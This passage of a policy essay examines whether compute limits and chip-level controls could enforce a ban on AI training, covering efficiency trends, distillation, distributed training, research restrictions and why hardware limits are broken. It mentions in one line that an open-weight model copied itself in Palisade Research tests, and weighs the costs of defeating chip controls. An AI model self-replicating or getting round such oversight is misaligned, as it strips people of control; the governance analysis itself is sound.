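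Other critics think tracking is the wrong remedy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that hardware designed to be modular and mobile cannot be confined, and recommends vetting customers better, supervising resellers and monitoring cloud services. Those measures would help with chip rental, which tracking cannot detect. But the Super Micro case, if prosecutors are right, involved people inside the manufacturer who misled its compliance staff. Vetting relies on the honesty of the people who do it, while a signed reply from the chip is evidence from outside the sales chain. The two approaches have different weaknesses, so there is a good case for using both.

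Nvidia's main public worry is that foreign customers will not trust a chip that reports to the US government. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia treats tracking and hidden back doors as the same problem, although timed checks need neither a back door nor a kill switch and the act requires neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, adds that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not what model it was training or what data it was processing. Chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as each chip's power use and temperature.

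The original draft's ban on disabling chips without due process should make the act easier for customers to accept. It also distinguishes the act from proposals for licences that disable a chip when they expire. But a smuggled chip that failed its location check would keep working until someone found it.

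## What happens to a compute limit as training becomes more efficient?

A compute limit can become ineffective even if nobody smuggles or hacks chips. The limit restricts the number of operations used in training, but the purpose of a ban is to prevent a capability, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and will take 10^24 in a few years. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would block the model now but allow it later.

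Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes. They express it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations as the year before.

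### How fast does the required compute fall?

The best-known estimate is that training becomes 3 times more efficient each year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others published it in a 2024 study of language models, and Scher and colleagues relied on it when they drafted MIRI's treaty. Ho, Denain and colleagues used newer data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated a factor of about 6. Peter Barnett of MIRI cites a range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*. The top figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

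Other estimates fall inside or below that range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the factor at around 1.6 when training data and model size stay fixed.

If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold fall takes:

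years = log 100 ÷ log r

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. It shows how long the requirement takes to fall to 10^24, above which the MIRI draft bans training, and to 10^22, below which a developer would not need permission.

| Yearly factor | Source | Years to reach 10^24 FLOP | Years to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 9.8 | 19.6 |
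| 3 | The 2024 study, used by Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 | MIRI Technical Governance Team, highest figure | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Finishing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month takes about 77,000 H100s, which would fill a very large and conspicuous data centre. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes only eight over the same period, half as many as the draft would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

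### Why the estimates disagree

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers have to infer it from the training compute, release date and test scores of existing models, and developers often keep the first of these secret. Ho and colleagues began by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in a simple way:

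C = k × log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b covers everything else, including better algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

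The result is very sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50, so the figure of 6 is only a rough central estimate.

Aaron Scher arrived at the estimate of 60 by fitting lines through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging the slopes gives 60 and another gives 16. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This method measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute, which is the relevant rate if a ban is meant to stop a known dangerous capability from spreading. For a capability that no model has reached yet, the slower estimates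 based on leading models are a better guide.

Researchers also disagree about whether small training runs benefit as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study had found between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much extra compute it needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others would multiply that by less than ten. Most of the remainder seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The main one was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

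A cap on compute would also cap any efficiency gain that grows with compute, so progress under a ban might be slower than the historical figures suggest, particularly on home computers. This is less reassuring for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate very large gains already at 10^23. Their evidence at that scale is also thin. Epoch AI points out that their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Ho adds that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

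### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic has indicated how little compute a leading model needs. In December 2026, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far less. Some of the models under that level advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

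*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more, and that the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Both points are fair, but the disclosure is still a problem for high thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Ansari reports that one group of researchers has recommended raising this to 10^26. At that level, the rule would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

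Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP has weakened in the same way. In March 2025, it was higher than the compute used in any training run. If the required compute has since fallen sixfold a year, a developer could now get the capability that took 10^27 FLOP then from about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the cap. The MIRI draft's limit is still well below the level that Anthropic disclosed, but at the same rate, efficiency gains would close a hundredfold gap in 2.6 years.

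### Distillation and longer reasoning

A threshold on a single training run also does not count compute that a developer uses elsewhere. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student's total leaves out the operations used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. That saving, about 33-fold, is roughly what two years of progress would bring if efficiency improved sixfold each year. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

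DistilBERT is old and tiny by today's standards, so the same ratio may not hold for current models. If it did, a student of DeepSeek-V3 would need only about 10^23 FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 itself, and would fall well within the MIRI draft's limit. The draft would let people keep using existing models, so many models could serve as teachers. However, DistilBERT was slightly weaker than its teacher. Distillation of this kind spreads existing capabilities, so it is less of a threat to a ban meant mainly to stop anyone from building something stronger.

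Regulators could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but they would then have to know where the training data came from, which is difficult when so much new text comes from AI models. Inspectors could examine the data for runs that need approval, but nobody would examine it for smaller runs. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to stay under a threshold.

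Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. This computation happens after training, so a training threshold does not count it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A well-drafted threshold would count reinforcement learning, which is a form of post-training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from computation that the threshold would miss.

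A limit on running models would close the gap only if it were strict. Aguirre's separate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on a finished system corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, so it would not affect ordinary use of reasoning models. Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window* that dangerous amounts of reasoning may need so much compute that only large, monitored clusters could supply it. That is plausible for the hardest problems, but every improvement in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed for reasoning as well as for training.

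### Training across distant sites

Distributed training methods reduce how often chips have to exchange data, and let distant sites work on the same model over ordinary internet connections. Many small clusters could then do a large training run together, even if none of them would need monitoring by itself. The MIRI draft would count chips that work on the same job as one cluster, which would make such a run illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

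Public distributed training runs are much smaller than those of the leading companies. One of the largest is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet in 2026. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model of this size needs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for every trillion tokens. That is more than 200 times below 10^26 FLOP but only 2.3 times below the draft's limit, so distributed training is close to what a strict ban would forbid.

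Leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish improvements to these methods. The methods weaken caps on the links between chips, but have less effect on a meter inside each chip, which counts operations wherever the chip is. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might defeat this, and mentions intelligence agencies as another option.

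### Could regulators keep lowering the threshold?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer, smaller models often outperform older, larger ones, and techniques such as distillation improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Hooker was writing about thresholds that trigger reports and safety tests, and she recommended thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk. The weakness is more serious for a ban, because a model below the threshold faces no restriction at all.

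Supporters of compute limits mostly accept that more efficient training weakens a fixed limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose tamper-proof caps on FLOP but concede that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. They want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. They cite the EU's AI Act as a precedent, since the European Commission can update the Act's threshold without a vote of the full Parliament.

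The panel would have to review the limit often. If training became six times more efficient each year, a limit reviewed annually would be six times too high by the end of each year. At 60 times a year, even a limit reviewed quarterly would be almost three times too high by the end of each quarter. A safety margin can absorb errors of this size, but the tests would reveal a more efficient method only after someone had used it and published the result, and a group breaking the ban would have no reason to publish. The panel may also face political pressure to raise the limit. The proposed change to the EU threshold would be an increase, and the US government repeatedly raised its ceilings on computer exports in the 1990s.

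A more basic problem with lowering the threshold is that the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks too. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, an allowance of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after about two and a half. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, the allowance would fall below one chip in about 19 months. Inspectors would then have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

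A built-in limit would also have to be adjustable, because a cap fixed permanently in a chip's circuitry would stay at its original level. A regulator could issue smaller licences as training methods improved, and flexHEG is meant to accept new rules without new hardware. However, anyone who obtained the key for changing the limit could raise it.

A limit could instead measure something closer to capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. A more efficient training method would lower the loss and so count against the limit, even if it used no more operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss takes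 no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would also work better as an agreement among cooperative companies than as a rule enforced by hardware, because a chip can count its operations but can't identify which of the numbers it produces is the loss.

### Memory limits on small clusters

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to address distributed training. Inspectors can work out a cluster's memory from the hardware's specifications. During training, a cluster must store each weight along with several other numbers, which often takes about 16 bytes per weight in total. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 80 billion weights at that rate.

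The MIRI draft already limits memory to this level, so it would not exclude a model as large as Covenant-72B. Cutting the limit to a quarter of that would restrict each site to around 20 billion weights, unless developers found a good way to divide the model between sites. The lower limit would burden universities and small companies, whose permitted work also needs memory.

A memory limit is useful only while dangerous models are large, and distillation and better data make small models more capable. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in some of Palisade Research's tests, has only 27 billion weights. A memory limit could probably delay distributed training for a while, but regulators would eventually have to lower it too.

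### Restricting research

If neither kind of limit can keep up with progress, the remaining option is to slow the progress. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary, because a cap on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better methods. They also worry about sudden jumps. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer alone reduced the required compute 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of normal progress, and another such advance might come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need too little compute for the limits to ever apply.

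Governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Enforcing restrictions on AI research would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. If inspectors found an unlisted method in an approved training run, they would also have evidence of forbidden research.

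These precedents are weaker than they look, because a nuclear programme needs materials and plants that inspectors can find, while an improvement in training can fit in a few pages of text. A training method could cross a border in a printed book, as the PGP encryption program did. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states might not let inspectors into classified programmes.

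The restrictions would considerably reduce freedom of research. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within it. How broad depends partly on where progress comes from, which is disputed. If most of it comes from a few rare inventions such as the transformer, a narrow rule might be enough. If most of it comes from better data, as Ho suspects, the rule would have to cover selecting and cleaning data, which developers of harmless specialised models also do. Tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work would also give governments a tool they could misuse, as the draft acknowledges.

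Imperfect restrictions on research could still help. Most AI researchers publish openly and build on one another's results, so a ban on publication and large projects would probably slow them down a great deal. If it cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 6 to a factor of 1.6, the draft's hundredfold margin would last almost ten years instead of 2.6. There is no evidence yet on whether restrictions could slow progress that much.

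### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and travel records are of little use if the researcher is an AI system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this speeds up development. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it examined the question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

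The worst case for a compute limit is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods for training AI, and the resulting systems improve them faster still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that, if such a loop is possible, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Whether the loop would keep accelerating depends on how much progress each increase in research effort produces. Epoch AI reports that estimates of this fall both above and below the level needed for acceleration, so existing data cannot settle the question.

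*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, offers some reassurance. If the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs, automated researchers under a compute cap would soon be unable to make full use of them. But the experiments used to study such improvements can be too small for a compute threshold to catch. Those in the paper used up to 10^18 FLOP, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform in about two minutes.

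Governments would then have to monitor what people use existing models for. Barnett suggests detecting forbidden work, such as AI research, or verifying that chips run only approved, non-dangerous models. The MIRI draft tries to confine its controls to training, but either measure would extend them to inference. The controls would also have to cover even small clusters if those could run a model capable of AI research. Barnett and the MIRI draft therefore favor a ban that takes effect before anyone trains such a model.

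## Why do built-in limits tend to be defeated?

More efficient training can make a compute limit obsolete, but most of the limits on consoles, films and graphics cards failed because someone broke them. Security researchers have explained such failures since the 1990s, but their explanations fit some devices much better than others.

### The owner as adversary

Most security measures protect a device's owner from outsiders, but a built-in limit restricts the owner. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) analysed this problem for smart cards, which contain a tiny computer. The owner of an ordinary computer usually controls its data too. With a prepaid card, the customer holds the card but the company that issued it owns the balance stored inside, so the customer can profit by changing the balance. The customer can also take the card to a laboratory, experiment "on his own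 terms" and destroy several cards to learn how they work. Such attacks had been particularly effective against pay-television cards, which control the channels a subscriber can watch.

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) argues that the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. One example is a security module that banks used to check customers' PINs. A service engineer could easily have defeated its alarm, but the banks were not worried because they kept the module under observation and closely controlled service visits. Supervision can therefore make a fairly weak device secure enough, but even a stronger device may fail when its owner can tamper with it at home.

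The owner also needs a motive to defeat the limit. Anderson points out that phone users have "no real motive" to break into their own SIM card, since its secret key only identifies them to the network. Payment cards and phone activation locks have lasted partly for the same reason. An AI chip that blocked forbidden training would be more like a pay-television card, because its owner might have much to gain from removing the limit.

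One solution is to keep the valuable thing out of the owner's hands. Schneier and Shostack describe phone cards that hold only an account number, while the phone company keeps the balance on its own computers. This is harder with an AI chip, because the valuable thing is the chip's ability to calculate. Renting out chips through the cloud comes closest, since the customer never holds the chip.

### One flaw in every copy

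*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) describes how a single design flaw can defeat every device that shares it. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but a flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make a card that opens every door. Only the first attacker needs any skill, because he can write software that repeats the attack and pass it to others. Schneier compares ordinary break-ins to house fires, which strike a few homes each year, and class breaks to floods, which strike a whole neighbourhood or none of it. Unlike floods, however, attackers deliberately look for the weakest point.

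In 2002, Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues applied similar reasoning to copy protection in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied files, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some users would manage to copy any widely sold work, that people would copy whatever interested them, and that fast connections would link them. One unprotected copy could then reach almost everyone who wanted it.

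Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if knowledge gained from breaking one device also worked on others, and gave DVD protection as a clear example. They found that copy protection typically lasted months to years before it was broken. Those times may overstate its strength, because most of it had guarded material that few people wanted.

Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) summed up the model as "break once, infringe anywhere", which applies only partly to AI chips. One leaked film is enough for everybody, but an unlocked chip adds only its own computing power, so a developer who needed 770 H100s would have to unlock them all. However, a method of exploiting a shared flaw could spread as the DVD program did. The weights of a forbidden model could also spread, so one successful violation might undo the ban for everyone.

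Defenders also have to find flaws before attackers do. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, from 2001, imagines a large program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw a year. The defenders have 10 million hours a year. The chance that they have found any particular flaw after T hours is:

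1 − e^(−T / 1,000,000,000)

After a year, the defenders have found some 10,000 flaws, but the chance that they have found the attacker's flaw is only about 1%. Anderson puts this chance at 10%, but the lower figure follows from the assumptions and strengthens the argument.

Anderson also suggests two ways defenders might catch up. A single repair can sometimes remove many flaws, and designers can make the security-critical part small enough that they can find all its flaws. The second method supports Petrie and Aarne's plan to keep the guarantee processor much simpler than the AI chip it monitors.

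### Makers with other priorities

A limit may also be weak because its maker has little reason to strengthen it. Anderson expects problems wherever the party able to protect a system does not suffer when the protection fails. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Schneier reached the same view independently, according to O'Reilly's *Economics of Security*.

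A forbidden training run would not directly harm the chipmaker, but a limit that slowed its chips or annoyed customers could reduce its sales. Biddle and colleagues made a similar point about proposals to build detectors for copied material into players and computers. They thought manufacturers were unlikely to adopt detectors widely unless the law required it, because a device with a detector is less useful to its buyer than a rival's device without one.

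Nvidia's mining limit fits this explanation, since the company earned money from miners as well as gamers. But Nvidia may have released the driver that removed part of the limit by mistake, and a more motivated company could have done the same. Microsoft had a stronger incentive to protect the Xbox One, because piracy threatened its income from games, and the console's security went unbroken for a long time.

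Buyers often cannot tell good security from bad, which discourages makers from paying for it. Anderson explains this with a used-car market where half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $2,000, so owners of the good cars refuse to sell. With limits on AI chips, there would also be some buyers who could tell the difference and would prefer the weaker limit.

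Independent testing helps only if the testers have the right incentives. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government itself tested the products it relied on. Later schemes let manufacturers choose and pay their evaluators, which encouraged manufacturers to look for lenient ones. A regulator that relied on a limit in AI chips would do better to run its own tests, and could make the manufacturer pay for failures.

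Governments have conflicting interests too. In another of Anderson's examples, an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in popular software can report it to protect its own citizens, or keep quiet and use it to spy on foreigners. A government that discovered a flaw in a treaty's built-in limit would be similarly tempted to keep quiet and use it to train AI in secret.

### Old hardware and new knowledge

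A manufacturer has to settle on a design before selling a device, but attackers can study the device for as long as anyone uses it. Biddle and colleagues predicted that attackers would defeat copy detectors in audio and video cards within days, while owners would expect the cards to last for years. The researchers thought forcing people to replace the cards would be intrusive and impractical.

A known weakness can persist for years, as one did in HDCP, the encryption used for video cables. Software updates can repair some flaws, but Rohlf expects limits on AI chips to be harder to update than ordinary software because the chips would be in an adversary's hands.

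Limits built into unchangeable hardware don't always fail quickly, as the Xbox One showed, but old AI chips would be more tempting targets than old consoles. As training became more efficient, the same chip could do a larger share of the work needed to train a forbidden model, so its owner might have a stronger reason to break the limit years after buying the chip.

### Laws against circumvention

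Governments can also punish people who break a limit. Section 1201 of the 1998 US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It also forbids making or selling tools designed mainly for that purpose, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*.

The law's supporters knew that experts would still break some protections, but they hoped to keep easy tools out of the shops so that most customers would not bother. In *Measuring the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against the Darknet* (2004), Fred von Lohmann, then a lawyer at the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, judged this a failure. He wrote that by 2004 film studios had won case after case against distributors of DVD-copying tools, but the tools were still widely available. Most people did not need one,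 because they could download films that experts had already unlocked.

Von Lohmann was campaigning against the law, but the evidence on DVDs is hard to dispute. CITP Blog's *DMCA, and Disrupting the Darknet* agreed that the law had failed to keep films off the darknet, but reported a suggestion that the law might still make the darknet more costly and difficult to use.

Legal threats work better against firms than against individuals, because firms have assets to lose and are easy to find. Biddle and colleagues observed that corporations mostly try to stay within the law and police their own networks. Courts effectively closed Napster, a music-sharing service that depended on a central index. Individuals can be deterred too. The threat of losing anonymity seems to have stopped the group behind the general bypass of Denuvo's copy protection. But copyright law does little to restrain governments.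 Section 1201 of US copyright law exempts authorised intelligence work by American agencies, and a foreign government could ignore it.

Section 1201 would be a poor legal basis for a ban on AI training because it protects copyrighted works. Companies have tried to apply it more broadly, as when the printer maker Lexmark invoked it against refilled toner cartridges. A ban would need its own law against removing the limit.

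The act contains a more useful precedent. Since 2000 it has prohibited making or importing VHS recorders without a specified copy-control technology, although it generally leaves manufacturers free to ignore copy-protection measures. A similar rule for AI chips would apply to every manufacturer selling in the country, so none would lose domestic customers to a rival whose chips lacked the limit.

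A law that deters researchers from publishing flaws can leave a limit weaker. In September 2000, a music-industry group publicly challenged experts to remove the hidden marks it planned to use to prevent copying. Edward Felten of Princeton University and colleagues succeeded, but the group threatened to sue them under the DMCA when they tried to present their results. They withdrew the paper and published it only after suing the group, as von Lohmann recounts.

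Section 1201 exempts encryption research and authorised security testing, and in June the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) began its tenth three-yearly review of further temporary exemptions. A law protecting limits on AI chips would need clear exemptions from the start. Otherwise, independent researchers might stop looking for flaws while foreign intelligence services kept looking.

### Reverse engineering with AI

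Working out how an undocumented device operates used to take experts months, but AI can now do much of the work. *You Bought It, They Bricked It* describes Humphries's 2026 project to replace the app that manages Apple's discontinued AirPort routers. Humphries used AI to help reconstruct the undocumented, encrypted protocol between the app and the routers, and the replacement program worked with six router models. Humphries estimates that repeating the reconstruction would take four to five days of human work instead of months.

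The estimate assumes that the next person already has Humphries' method, and the comparison with months is a judgement, not a measurement. The project also needed a lot of human judgement. Even so, the project suggests that designers should no longer count on a shortage of experts to protect a secret design.

Humphries notes that even when attackers understand how a device works, its manufacturer can still block replacement software through remote attestation or credentials that only the manufacturer holds. AI therefore mainly threatens limits that rely on a secret design. A limit that relies on a well-protected private key would be safer, although attackers could use AI to search for mistakes in the code around it.

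Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws too. In Anderson's example of a program with a million flaws, the effect depends on how much faster both sides become:

| Speed of both sides | Flaws the attacker finds in a year | Chance that defenders have found a given flaw | Attacker's flaws that defenders have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times as fast | 10 | 10% | 9 |
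| 100 times as fast | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A moderate increase in speed helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed, but a very large increase helps the defenders because they then find almost every flaw. The figures are only illustrative, since some real flaws are harder to find than others.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, which is easiest before the chips leave the factory, so AI would help them most at that stage.

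### How far does the argument go?

These explanations give good reason to expect attacks on any limit that is worth defeating and is built into a device its owner controls, but they do not show that every such limit will fail soon. Payment-card chips, for example, still work even though criminals have an obvious motive to copy them.

The darknet argument also depends on how easily a discovery spreads. Biddle and colleagues were writing about products with thousands or millions of users, not military or industrial secrets. They thought even weak copy protection could be highly effective if people shared files only within small, isolated groups. A developer who defeated a limit on AI training would probably keep the method secret, so it might spread slowly, but the regulator might not hear of it either.

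Even a limit that eventually fails can be useful. Denuvo's protection was worth most to publishers in the first 12 weeks after a game's release. Under a ban, a 12-week delay could give inspectors time to find an illegal cluster, but it would achieve little if nobody was looking. Schneier concludes that designers should assume class breaks will happen and build systems that remain secure when they do. For a ban, that would mean having other ways to detect forbidden training once the chip's limit fails.

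## Would limits on AI training fare better than earlier limits did?

Supporters of limits on AI training base much of their case on how much harder these limits would be to evade in secret than those on games consoles. Someone who unlocked a console needed only one, and nobody inspected their home. A developer who wanted to train a leading AI model in secret would have to unlock thousands of chips, run them together for months and hide the building. How much this difference helps depends mostly on where a ban sets its threshold and on whether the violator is a company or a government.

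### Thousands of chips in one place

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes computing power as detectable, because nobody can buy or run the tens of thousands of chips needed for advanced training without attracting attention; excludable, because suppliers can withhold chips; and quantifiable, because inspectors can count them.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it does useful work at 4 × 10^14 a second:

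chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

These chips would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would use up to 22 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 18,000 American homes.

If every chip has its own keys and breaking into one costs $10,000, as in the earlier example, unlocking all 32,000 chips would cost $320 million, which a rich state could afford. The labour might be a bigger obstacle. If a laboratory could open one chip a day without ruining it, a hundred laboratories would need most of a year, and any of their staff might reveal the work.

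A class break would remove that obstacle, because the violator would pay for it only once. Even if finding the flaw cost $50 million, it would add about $1,600 per chip to the cost of the first training run and almost nothing to the cost of the next.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower, so a violator needs proportionally fewer chips to exceed it. The earlier figure of 770 chips assumed a 30-day run at 50% utilisation. A developer who can wait 90 days needs fewer than half as many, even at 40% utilisation.

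| | Unlocking a console | Training with 10^26 FLOP | Training with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices needed | 1 | About 32,000 H100s | About 320 H100s |
| Price of the devices | A few hundred dollars | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Electricity for the chips | Negligible | 22 megawatts | 0.2 megawatts |
| Breaking in one device at a time, at $10,000 each | $10,000 | $320 million | $3.2 million |
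| Using a class break that someone has already found | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

A training run near the draft's limit would draw too little power to stand out much. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial building. Monitoring power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and Ansari found no study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

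The argument from numbers is therefore strong for a ban on the largest training runs and fairly weak for the MIRI draft. But Scher and colleagues had good reason to set their limit low, because training keeps getting more efficient. A government choosing a threshold faces a tradeoff, since a lower one gives a larger safety margin but allows violations to be smaller and harder to notice.

Another advantage of a ban over export controls is that, if China joined, its own police would look for undeclared clusters. Smugglers who bring chips into China now break American law, but the Chinese authorities have little reason to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect governments under a ban to search distributors' sales records, interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and require owners to report their chips. These ordinary police methods should work against most companies, but they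 would not work against a government that was cheating.

### Leaving evidence instead of keeping everyone out

Many earlier limits worked only if they prevented the violation outright. Once a pirate had copied a film, it hardly mattered whether the disc showed signs of tampering. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly propose tamper-proof caps on AI chips that would ideally make forbidden training impossible or prohibitively difficult, although they would also add chip tracking and legal controls.

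Ansari asks only that a state's tampering leave evidence, and uses as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency relies heavily on seals and accounting. A seal only has to be very hard to open and replace without leaving a trace, not keep anyone out of a container. For accounting, a plant declares how much material it holds and inspectors check this against what they find. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and, in a passage that Scher and colleagues quote, counts over 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

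The MIRI draft would set up similar accounts for chips. Each government would register the type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, so nobody could write off working chips as scrap.

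Inspectors would not have to open every chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose taking a random sample of about one in 1,000 new devices, testing how each reacts to tampering and imaging its circuits in detail. They also propose random inspections of chips already in use, to which the same arithmetic applies. If inspectors examine a share p of all chips and n chips have been compromised, the chance that at least one of those is in the sample is:

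1 − (1 − p)^n

| Compromised chips | Chance of sampling one, at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of sampling one, at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 16 | 2% | 15% |
| 320 | 27% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
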